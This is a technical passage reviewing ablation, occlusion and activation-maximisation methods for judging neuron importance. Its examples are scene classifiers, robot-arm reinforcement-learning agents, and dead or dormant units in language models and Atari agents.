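| Units zeroed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
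| 492 least important for ski resort | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The damage looks smaller on the two-way scale than in the class accuracies of the bed example. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises about 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

In the last row, removing the "least important" units almost destroys the classifier because Bau and colleagues ranked the units by their importance to only one class, ski resorts. A unit for beds or altars doesn't help tell ski resorts from other scenes, so it ranks near the bottom, although the network may need it to recognize bedrooms or churches. The 20 remaining units are enough to separate ski resorts from everything else, but they carry very little information for telling the other 364 classes apart.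 An overall accuracy of 2.1% is equivalent to getting about eight classes entirely right and all the others entirely wrong.

The 20 ski-resort units also affect other classes. Removing them lowers all-class accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 255 of the 36,500 validation images. Only 100 of the 36,500 show ski resorts, so more than half of the loss falls on other classes. Across the network, the units that best matched a recognisable concept were important to many classes, and units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. This weakens the inference from results about class selectivity to conclusions about whether recognisable units are useful to study, because a unit that detects snow, for example, can be easy to interpret without being selective for any single class. Morcos and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that they measured selectivity for classes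 and not for features.

### How much of the largest drop is noise?

Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that zeroing it causes in any of the 365 classes. This number will be positive even for a unit with no special relation to any class, because zeroing any unit shifts the scores a little. Images on which two classes were nearly tied may then change label, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In a class with few test images, these changes rarely cancel exactly, and taking the largest drop selects the class where the imbalance lowers accuracy most.

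A simple model gives the scale of the problem. Suppose an ablation turns a share $q$ of all images from right to wrong and an equal share from wrong to right, regardless of class. For a class with $n$ test images, the drop in accuracy averages zero, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{n}}.$$

The largest of 365 such drops is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above zero. Zhou and colleagues report 200 validation images per scene class, but Bau and colleagues report 100 for what seems to be the same collection, so the table shows both.

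| Share of images changing in each direction | Largest drop by chance, 200 images per class | Largest drop by chance, 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 3% | 5 points | 7 points |
| 5% | 7 points | 9 points |

The bed unit's 23-point drop is well outside this range. With 100 images per class, chance would produce a drop that large only if the labels of about 30% of all images changed in each direction, which is hard to believe of one unit. The evidence is weaker that, for over half of the units, zeroing the unit alone lowers accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many labels changed in each direction, and if 5% did, chance would produce a drop close to 10 points. Some of those drops are probably real, but their sizes are likely to be inflated.

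Classes also differ in how easily they lose accuracy. A network that barely separates youth hostels from bedrooms may start misclassifying many youth hostels whenever anything in the layer changes. The drop in accuracy would recur on new images, so it wouldn't be sampling noise, but it would be little evidence of what the unit does.

Two of Zhou and colleagues' checks bear on these worries. In one, they zeroed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Picking the class with the largest drop inflates that drop for both directions and single units, but it was still larger for single units. However, zeroing single units also did slightly more overall damage, so it may simply have changed more labels. In the other check, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which class its removal would hurt most. On units from two networks it had not seen, the classifier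 was right 38 to 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing, a gap that pure noise could not produce. A fairer baseline would always guess the class that ablations damage most often, since an easily damaged class could be the right answer for many units, but they don't report one.

A direct control would be to split the test images in two, find the class whose accuracy drops most on one half, and measure that class's drop on the other. Sampling noise would average out to zero on the second half. Repeating the procedure with random ablations of the same size would show how much of the remaining drop any such disturbance would cause.

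Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used both controls, though on groups of units. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels and added a trained readout to name the 1,000 classes. With a separate set of images, they found units that responded to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and then zeroed each group. For each group, they used half of the validation images to identify the ten classes whose accuracy fell most, and measured the change on the other half. Zeroing the face units lowered top-five accuracy on their ten classes by 53.2 points, while zeroing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4. Zeroing random groups of the same size did not produce meaningful differences between classes.

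This is strong evidence that groups of similar units have class-specific roles. Bau and colleagues' results for all 365 scenes also support this conclusion, because they are averages over every class, not just the worst affected. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. There is no comparable split-half result to show how many single units have a large effect on some class.

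Zeroing the same number of units can disturb a network by different amounts, because some units have much larger activations than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) accounts for this when ablating whole blocks of layers, by comparing each real ablation with a control that shuffles the same changes among the channels and keeps their overall magnitude. For single blocks, the real ablation and the control did similar damage to accuracy. But shuffling can be unusually harsh, because it puts large values into channels that normally have small ones. In the first layer of another image network, DeiT, the control lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, so even a size-matched control needs checking.

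### Training networks to have fewer selective units

All these ablations remove units from a finished network whose other weights developed alongside them. They can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

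where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. On CIFAR-10, cutting a 20-layer network's selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% for the Tiny ImageNet network at $\alpha = 5$.

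Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had merely moved the class information from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations of activations with the highest selectivity. These generally became less selective too, so the penalty had not merely moved the information. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty hardly changed the selectivity of the best combinations. The information that distinguishes classes was still available there, but it was less clear in single units.

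These experiments show that networks can classify well with units that are much less selective, but not that an ordinary network would still classify well without the selective units it has. The bed unit may be necessary for this AlexNet even if another AlexNet can classify well without one.

The effect of zeroing selective channels also depends on depth. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed 50-layer ImageNet networks through training, zeroing either the most selective channels first or channels in random order. In the first three of the network's four modules, random removal did more damage throughout training. In the last module, removing the selective channels did more damage, even to overall accuracy. This result suggests that selective units would matter in the last convolutional layer, where Bau and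 colleagues' units and AlexNet's bed unit were located.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that many selective units in early layers are left over from a stage of training in which they were useful. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. Penalising it from the beginning harmed the final network, but starting the penalty at the fifth pass through the training images made little difference.

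### What "important" means under each measure

A small drop in overall accuracy means that the network seldom depends on the unit to classify an image correctly, as long as all its other units are intact. Someone who wants a smaller network and values every class equally can use this to decide which units to remove. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a unit does, because a unit that is vital to one of 365 scene classes gets nearly the same score as one that does nothing. A drop in class accuracy, if it holds up on new images, means that this network relies on the unit for that class. The two-way score measures only whether the network can still distinguish the class from all the others. Training with a selectivity penalty tests the importance of a kind of unit, and a particular network can still depend on some units of an unimportant kind.

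Recent work mostly measures effects by class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz in an audio model affected genre classification more than zeroing random neurons did. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by their association with the tail in a single photograph of a Birman cat. Zeroing the channels in that order systematically changed the probability of "Birman" across other photographs of the breed. This shows that the channels contribute to "Birman", but showing that the contribution is specific to that class would require the same measurements for other breeds.

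Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, treat importance as more than one quantity. They tested single weights instead of units, measuring the loss of accuracy after removal, sensitivity to altered values, and whether retraining could repair the damage. The 10% of weights with the largest values overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

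In the MambaVision experiments, a block's effect on accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with its effect on the log-probability of the correct class.

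## Robot arms tested with both methods, and filters that only looked dead

Dai and colleagues ran occlusion and zero ablation on the same networks, which control simulated robot arms, and compared the results with how often the arms reached their targets. They also used activation maximisation, which searches for the input image that activates a channel most strongly. For one channel the search produced an almost black picture, so the channel looked "dead", as if it output zero for every camera image. But zeroing it lowered the arm's success rate from 81% to 72%.

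### Two arms and eight kinds of agent

In both tasks, a red ball appears at a random position, and the arm has to bring its end to within 10 cm of the ball's centre. For the Fetch arm, the ball lies on a table, within a 21 by 31 cm area, and the network sets how far the gripper moves in each of three directions. In the harder task, with the Jaco arm, the ball can be anywhere in a cube 40 cm wide, and the network sets the speeds of six joints.

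At each timestep the network receives a colour camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. The image passes through two convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one timestep to the next. The last layer outputs scores for the possible actions and an estimate of future reward. Some agents also receive the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints, which enter the network after the convolutional layers.

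Dai and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the ball and 0 otherwise. Half of the agents trained with domain randomisation, which changes the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every timestep. The agents also differed in which arm they controlled, Fetch or Jaco, and in whether they received joint inputs. This made eight kinds of agent, with five copies of each. They tested the agents on fixed grids of 80 Fetch targets and 250 Jaco targets, with 20 timesteps to reach each one.

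All but one of the agents reached almost every target under the simulator's standard visuals. The Jaco agent trained with randomised visuals and no joint inputs averaged only 65.0%, even though the standard scene looks simpler than the randomised ones.

### Blurring the screen of a game

The occlusion maps build on a method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed for networks that play Atari video games. They blurred a small region instead of covering it with Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, which might even raise a classifier's confidence that it sees an elephant. For a frame $I$ and a blurred copy $A$ of it, the altered frame is

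$$\Phi = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the mask $M$ is a soft spot that fades from its centre outwards. In the game Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels and makes its exact position uncertain. The score for a location is half the squared distance between the network's action scores with and without the blur.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent played equally convincingly, but their maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps also helped people pick the agent with the more robust strategy. Of 31 students, 35.5% picked the control agent after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did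 after watching the same videos with maps.

An absence of saliency is harder to interpret. As the ball approached the Pong agent's paddle, the saliency map showed almost nothing on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's path is fully predictable, so the agent needs little information from each frame. But they blurred only the newest frame, and the agent's LSTM layer may already hold the ball's position and speed. A blank spot on the ball therefore means that the newest frame's view of it adds little, and the agent may still rely heavily on the ball.

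### From blur to an average image

For image location $(m, n)$, Dai and colleagues' occlusion score is the Euclidean distance

$$S_{m,n} = \lVert F(x) - F(x^{occ}_{m,n}) \rVert_2,$$

where $F$ gives the network's outputs and $x^{occ}_{m,n}$ is the image with that location covered. Like Greydanus and colleagues' score, it has no sign. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes a signed alternative, which is how far the covering lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value.

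When blur was used to cover part of the image, some of the robot agents responded to the blurred spot as if it were the target. This makes the resulting map misleading, because each new position of the blur creates a new apparent target. Dai and colleagues regard this as a failing of the method, not necessarily of the agent.

They therefore averaged many camera frames from ordinary test runs and covered each location with a circle, 5 pixels in radius, taken from the same place in the average image. The ball appears somewhere different in each run, so it largely vanishes from the average. Covering the ball this way comes close to testing what the agent would do if the ball weren't there.

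The average image should work less well as a cover for things that don't move. The fixed base of an arm looks the same in the average as it does in every frame, so covering it changes almost nothing. A blank map there would not show that the agent could do without seeing the base.

### When the map and the arm disagree

Dai and colleagues compared the maps with the agents' behaviour by adding a second object to the scene, either a ball of another colour or a red object of another shape. The maps and behaviour agreed in some cases. For example, the Fetch agents coped better with the differently coloured ball than with the red object, and their maps showed the same difference.

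Other saliency maps did not match the effect of the distractors. Both Jaco agents trained without randomised visuals lost more than 70% of their performance to a distractor. The one with joint inputs fell from reaching 99.5% of targets to 25.8% when the red object was present. But only the agent without joint inputs had much saliency on the distractors. The corresponding Fetch agent also had high saliency on them, yet Dai and colleagues report that the distractors barely affected its performance.

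One possible reason is that the map measures changes in the action scores, but the arm's movement, like a classifier's accuracy, changes only when a different option gets the highest score. Errors can also build up over 20 timesteps, while each map describes only one frame.

The behavioural results also depend on where the distractor is placed. Dai and colleagues repeated the test with the distractor in nine places, using the best copy of each kind of agent. These are the percentages of targets reached.

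| Arm | Randomised visuals | Joint inputs | Ball of another colour | Red object of another shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 79 | 44 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 75 | 35 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 84 | 50 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 86 | 49 |
| Jaco | no | no | 31 | 18 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 45 | 20 |
| Jaco | yes | no | 69 | 41 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 91 | 46 |

They describe the effect of location as relatively small, which is hard to reconcile with the last row, because Jaco agents of that kind still reached 97.0% of targets with the red object present in the original test. The first row matters more for the maps. The Fetch agent in that row is the one whose map seemed to give a false alarm, but it missed more than half of its targets with the red object in nine places. The map may therefore have been a better guide than the original behavioural test.

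Saliency on the arm itself is also hard to see in the Jaco maps, because the area around the target dominates them. This is true even for the agent trained with randomised visuals and no joint inputs, which can locate its own arm only by looking. When Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible, that agent's success rate fell to almost zero, while the Jaco agent with both randomised visuals and joint inputs still reached 91.6% of targets. Some of the drop may have occurred because an invisible robot is a strange scene for any of these networks. Dai and colleagues note that someone who already expects saliency on the arm can find it, which is little help to someone using a map to discover what an agent needs.

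### Zeroing one channel at a time

Dai and colleagues ablated the best of the five copies of each kind of agent. They zeroed the channels of the first and second convolutional layers one at a time, and each time ran the arm on all 80 Fetch targets or on one plane of 125 Jaco targets. They did this under standard visuals and again with random noise added to the camera image.

Zeroing a single channel had little effect on the Fetch agents. One draft of the paper reports an exception, where removing a first-layer channel raised one agent's failure rate to 40%. That channel probably helped locate the target. The effects on the Jaco agents varied much more. A few first-layer channels were highly important, while the effects in the second layer were more even.

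Dai and colleagues suggest that the Jaco task's greater complexity explains the difference between the arms, but the 10 cm tolerance probably contributes too. A gripper that always went to the middle of the Fetch area would come close enough to succeed on about 48% of it, since a circle with a radius of 10 cm covers 314 of the 651 square centimetres. The same tolerance covers only about 7% of the Jaco cube. An ablation could therefore shift the Fetch gripper's aim by several centimetres without making it miss many more targets, so a stable success rate doesn't show that the channel had no effect on the movement.

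Zeroing a channel sometimes raised the success rate, but only when an agent was performing below its best under conditions it had not been trained for, such as camera noise. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the training conditions. They may be right, but a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, because an agent that already reaches every target can't improve. An agent that reaches half of them has many near misses that a slight disturbance might turn into successes. With dozens of channels to try, some ablations are also likely to raise the success rate by chance.

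Dai and colleagues had expected randomised visuals to produce redundant channels, which would make each ablation less harmful. In one draft, they conclude that this happened, because the agents trained with randomised visuals did better under ablation when the camera was noisy. They withdraw the claim in the revised text because those agents were already better in noise before any ablation, and the effects of ablation varied at least as much around their baseline.

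### What an almost black picture can mean

Activation maximisation starts from an image of random pixels and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's average activation fastest. If $g$ is the gradient (the list of how much the activation would rise for a small increase in each pixel value), each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

Dai and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 steps. Before each step they slightly rescaled, shifted and blurred the image, to discourage patterns that excite the channel but look like static. After each step they forced the pixel values back into the range 0 to 1. Several filters in the first layer of the Jaco agents yielded nothing recognisable, and the paper calls them "dead".

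Zeroing a silent channel has no effect, so a real drop from 81% to 72% means that the filter was active on at least some test images. The drop doesn't explain why the search made the filter look dead.

One possibility is that a filter's weights are close to zero but its bias is positive, so it outputs nearly the same number for every image, like unit $b$ in the three-unit network. The search then has almost no slope to follow, but zeroing the filter still shifts the sums in the second layer, which learned with that constant present. Dai and colleagues started all biases at zero, so training would have had to create the positive bias.

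Dai and colleagues guarded against this problem elsewhere in the same study. They tested the LSTM layer by fixing its state at its average value, because the network might have learned to rely on a constant offset. For the Jaco agent with randomised visuals and joint inputs, this lowered success from 99.1% to 74.6%. The LSTM had looked dispensable in another test, where resetting its weights to their random starting values did little harm to nearly all the agents. Random recurrent weights can still carry information forward in time, so the agent may need the memory without needing to train it. Dai and colleagues did not repeat the average-value test on the black filter, though it would have shown whether the network relied on the filter for a constant or for a changing signal.

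A black image could also be the correct result for a working filter. A first-layer filter with negative weights and a positive bias detects dark areas, so a black image activates it most. If its bias were zero or negative, it would be inactive on every image, so zeroing it could not have made the arm miss any targets.

Or the search may have failed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the problem is generally non-convex, meaning it can have many separate peaks, and following the gradient leads at best to a nearby one. A filter whose ReLU outputs zero across the whole starting image has no gradient, so the search can't begin, even if another image would excite the filter strongly.

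The published settings make a failed search, or some other fault, more likely than it first appears. Each step has a length of 0.1, so 20 steps can move the image a distance of at most 2. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so this can lower its average brightness by at most $2/\sqrt{12288}$, or about 0.018, from a starting value of about 0.5. The gradient steps alone therefore can't turn random pixels black. The darkness may come from black borders added when the image is rescaled and shifted, from how the picture was prepared for display, or from code that differs from the published procedure. A filter with no gradient should leave a blurred grey image, unless the program divides zero by zero and draws the undefined result as black.

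Even a successful search describes only the peak of a channel's response. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows a picture that strongly excites a classifier's "bell pepper" output but that no person would recognise as a pepper. Dai and colleagues recommend also looking at the real images that excite a channel most. These images would reveal a filter that responds to ordinary scenes, although *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns that a network can be built so that a unit's top natural images misrepresent what it usually responds to. The simplest way to check only whether the filter is silent is to record its activation while the arm is reaching.

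### Eleven targets, and a baseline that doesn't fit

With 125 targets, a fall from 81% to 72% is a fall from about 101 successes to 90. If the two runs were independent samples, for instance because the arm started from different positions, the 9-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.3 points. A difference of 1.7 standard errors is suggestive, but one that large occurs by chance fairly often.

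The test was probably more precise than this, because both runs used the same targets and the agent always took its highest-scoring action. If the starting positions were also the same, rerunning the intact agent would give the same 101 successes, and any change would show that the filter was active. It would still be unclear how specific the effect was. The ablated agent might have missed 11 targets that the intact agent reached and gained none, or missed 30 and gained 19, which would look more like a general disturbance. All the other channels in that agent were also ablated, and if many of those ablations also moved the success rate by 9 points, this filter's effect would not be unusual.

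There is also some doubt about which agent produced the result. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the Jaco agent with randomised visuals and joint inputs, but agents of that kind reached 99.1% of targets on average, and the ablations used the best copy. A baseline of 81% fits the Jaco agent with randomised visuals and no joint inputs much better, since its best copy failed on around 20% of targets. A mislabelling would explain the number. However, one draft describes this second agent as the exception to the pattern of dead filters in the Jaco networks, because it has to rely on vision alone, so the dead filters fit the agent with joint inputs better.

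This affects how strong the example is as evidence, because losing a visual filter should hurt an agent more if it has no other way to locate its arm. The figures here come from the preprint. Anyone citing the 81% should check it against the peer-reviewed version, which Dai and colleagues published in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

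## When a unit can be called dead

Two claims connect zero ablation with dead units. One is that zeroing a ReLU unit imitates a dead one, which outputs zero for every input. The other is that a unit must be dead if zeroing it changes nothing.

Zeroing a unit imitates death in a narrow sense, because the layers above receive a zero in both cases. But when a unit dies during training, the other weights keep changing and can make up for it. Ablation removes the unit from a finished network that hasn't adjusted to the loss, so it can do more damage than an early death would have.

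Inferring that a unit is dead because zeroing it has no effect is even less reliable. In the three-unit network of the opening section, zeroing unit $c$ changes nothing on the three images where its activation is already zero, but on (0, 1) it raises the output from −1 to 3, the largest effect of any unit on any image.

### How a ReLU unit dies

Let $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ be a ReLU unit's summed input and $h = \max(0, z)$ its output. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight:

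$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot x_j.$$

The middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an input that makes $z$ negative does not change the unit's weights or bias. If $z$ is negative for all the training data, gradient descent cannot adjust them to make $z$ positive again.

A single large step can cause this. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a unit has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and that at $x = 1$ the slope $\partial L / \partial h$ is 2. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step lowers the weight to 0.4 and the bias to 0, and the unit still responds to every positive input. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step lowers them to −0.5 and −0.9. The sum is then −0.9 or less for every possible $x$, so the unit permanently outputs zero.

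The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) names high learning rates and large negative biases as the main factors that make dead units more likely. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes a unit with only positive inputs and only negative weights. Its sum can't be positive unless the bias makes it so. The paper proposes pruning some of the unit's connections, which can bring the sum back above zero.

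A silent unit in a deeper layer can still become active again, because its inputs can change as earlier layers learn, even while its own weights are stuck. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through an example of this in a toy network, and notes that inactive units are common at single training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, use "dying" for units with outputs near zero, and their analysis of a single unit suggests that such units may just be learning slowly.

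*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) gives the strictest definition. An input belongs to a unit's "dead set" if it gives the unit's parameters no gradient, and the unit is dead if all of the data lies in that set. A unit that is dead on one data set may therefore be active on another.

*AP* (2022), a paper on pruning, uses "dead" much more loosely. Its "dead neuron rate" is the share of units that output zero on a training sample, averaged over the samples. In the opening example, three units run on four images give 12 activations, and 5 of them are zero. The dead neuron rate is therefore 42%, even though no unit outputs zero on all four images.

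### Four units that can look alike

The table compares four kinds of unit. Three of the examples come from the opening network, and the last is the added unit $d = \text{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2)$, which has an output weight of 0.

| Unit | Example | Zeroing it | Covering patches and watching the unit | Counting its activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on every input tested | $c$, if the test set lacks (0, 1) | No change on any tested input | Usually no change, but a covered image may switch it on | Zero |
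| Silent on this input only | $c$ on (1, 1) | No change here, but a change on other inputs | May switch on | Above zero over the whole test set |
| Constant, used as an offset | $b$ | The same change on every input | No change | Active on every input |
| Active but ignored downstream | $d$ | No change on any input | Clear changes | Active on many inputs |

Zeroing can't distinguish a unit that never activates from one whose output later layers don't use, but counting activations can. However, counting can't identify a unit with a constant nonzero output, such as unit $b$, which gets the highest possible count even though its output never depends on the image. The robot arm's black filter may have been constant in the same way.

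Covering patches can also show that a unit that seemed dead can still activate. If the test set lacks (0, 1), unit $c$ is inactive on every test image. Covering $p_1$ in the image (1, 1) produces the missing image, and $c$ activates. In a real network, the unit might be responding to the cover itself, so it would be worth looking for a natural image that also activates it.

A unit with a flat response isn't necessarily silent. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for smooth activation functions and under some further assumptions, that a unit outputs zero over a whole set of inputs exactly when its output has zero slope everywhere in the set and is zero for at least one input. The second condition excludes offsets like unit $b$.

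Real units can also fall between these kinds. Morcos and colleagues found many highly selective units in MNIST networks that could be removed with little effect on the loss. These units aren't dead, since a unit must be active to be selective, but the loss alone can't show whether later layers don't use them or other units compensate for their removal.

### Silent neurons in language models

The largest published counts of silent units come from language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a feed-forward block expands the list of numbers representing a token into a longer hidden layer, then projects it back to its original length. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that use ReLU in these hidden layers. Each hidden neuron adds its own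 fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's representation, so a neuron at zero adds nothing.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron dead if it was never active on a collection of more than 20 million tokens. The collection included Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and European parliamentary proceedings. In the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them.

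The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It normalises (rescales) a layer's numbers after each block, whereas the other models do so before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference, though they didn't train two otherwise identical models to check. If they are right, the number of dead neurons depends on a design detail that has little to do with what the model can do.

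Neurons that never activate in a sample may be incapable of activating, or they may respond to patterns too rare to occur in it. The second explanation is plausible because the layers with the most dead neurons are also those where live neurons activate least often. Many live neurons in these layers respond to just a few tokens. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that detect groups of one to five tokens, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Other neurons activate only at the first few positions of a text, so an experimenter who discarded those positions would count them as dead.

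### What no activation in n inputs shows

If a unit is active on a share $p$ of all inputs, the chance that it stays silent on $n$ independent inputs is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the silence doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Unit $c$ is active on one image in four, so three randomly drawn images would all fail to activate it 42% of the time. It takes 11 images to bring that chance below 5%.

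The table applies the bound to four studies, treating every token or game state as independent.

| Study | Inputs on which the unit must be silent | Highest activation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Sokar and colleagues | 64 game states | 5 in 100 |
| *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* | 8,192 tokens | 4 in 10,000 |
| Cetin and colleagues | about 1 million tokens | 3 in a million |
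| Voita and colleagues | over 20 million tokens | 1.5 in 10 million |

Even at the last bound, a neuron could have been active about 27,000 times during OPT's training, which Voita and colleagues put at 180 billion tokens.

Tokens from the same text aren't independent either, so the true bounds are weaker than these. A neuron that responds to one unusual topic might be active many times in one text and never in the others. If the 20 million tokens came in texts of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT accepts, there would be fewer than 10,000 texts. If we count each text as one observation, a neuron that was never active could still respond to a topic that appears in up to about 3 texts in 10,000.

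The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of input missing from the sample, such as text in another language or partly covered images. A unit that rarely activates may still be decisive on the few inputs that activate it.

### Removing and reviving silent neurons

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) tested whether silent units come back as training continues. Early in training, a unit that was silent for a whole batch of 8,192 tokens could become active again. Somewhat later, once the number of units in use had settled in every layer, about 30% were silent. The experimenters masked all of these and ran the final 90% of training without them. They take silence at that stage as strong evidence that a model can lose the unit without performing worse. This is better evidence than a sample of 8,192 tokens alone, because the model would have had a long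 time in training to make use of the units.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, made neurons go silent on purpose to save computation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the size of its hidden activations. They counted a neuron as dead at a given training step if it was silent on all of that step's roughly 1 million tokens. At the penalty they recommend, over 30% of neurons were dead on average across layers, mostly from early in training. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty.

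Cetin and colleagues then tried to revive the dead neurons. After each training step, they moved the incoming gate weights of any dead neuron a tenth of the way towards fresh random values. This almost eliminated dead neurons, and accuracy rose to 46.6%. They describe this as a small boost, but elsewhere they attribute differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points between models to chance. The model's loss was practically the same, at 2.298 with revival and 2.297 without. So a model of this size seems to do about as well with nearly a third of its neurons silent as with almost all of them in use.

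Their models only partly match the pattern across layers that Voita and colleagues found. Without the penalty, the first few layers were again the least active, but activity peaked around layer 13, still in the first half of the network.

### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

Dead units matter more if a network has to keep learning new things. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mainly with DQN, an agent that learns Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, they computed the score

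$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|},$$

which is the unit's average activation divided by the average for its layer. A unit is "$\tau$-dormant" if its score is at most $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$ the unit must be completely silent on the sample, while $\tau = 0.1$ includes units with up to a tenth of the layer's average activation.

The percentage of silent units rose steadily as the agents trained, probably because DQN calculates its training targets from its own estimates, so the targets keep changing. Sokar and colleagues tested this explanation with an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of silent units fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the labels were shuffled every 20 passes through the data, with a jump at each shuffle. The number also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but fell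 if the targets were fixed too.

Sokar and colleagues estimated the scores from only 64 game states, but they found about the same percentage of dormant units with 1,024. If many of the units that seemed dormant in the smaller sample had been responding to a few states in 100, most of them would have responded in the larger sample.

Pruning dormant units during training did not reduce the agents' performance. Removing a completely silent unit can't immediately change a network's output, because the unit was already contributing zero. But the agents also performed as well after further training without the units, which suggests that the units wouldn't have become useful later.

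A method called ReDo periodically gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It improved average scores across 17 Atari games, most clearly when the agents made more training updates for each step of play. Resetting random units or the most active ones made performance collapse. On simulated robots, ReDo preserved performance but didn't improve it, perhaps because the networks were already larger than the tasks needed.

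Pruning and resetting thus serve different purposes. The dormant units contributed nothing to the agent's current play, but they took up capacity that the agent could have used to learn. A unit that ReDo has just reset is also an example of an active unit that has no effect on later layers. Its outgoing weights are zero, so zeroing the unit changes nothing, but training can change those weights at the next update.

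Zero gradients from ReLU may be only part of the explanation. Sokar and colleagues tried leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so some gradient always gets through. This reduced the number of dormant units only slightly. But they ran this comparison with $\tau = 0.1$, and a unit whose sum is always negative could easily fall below that threshold while still learning slowly.

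Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that the score becomes unreliable in newer agents. They attribute this to leaky ReLU, normalisation, and designs that sum several branches before the activation function. In one such network, which controlled a simulated walking dog, ReDo reset many units that were still receiving large gradients and failed to reset others with small gradients.

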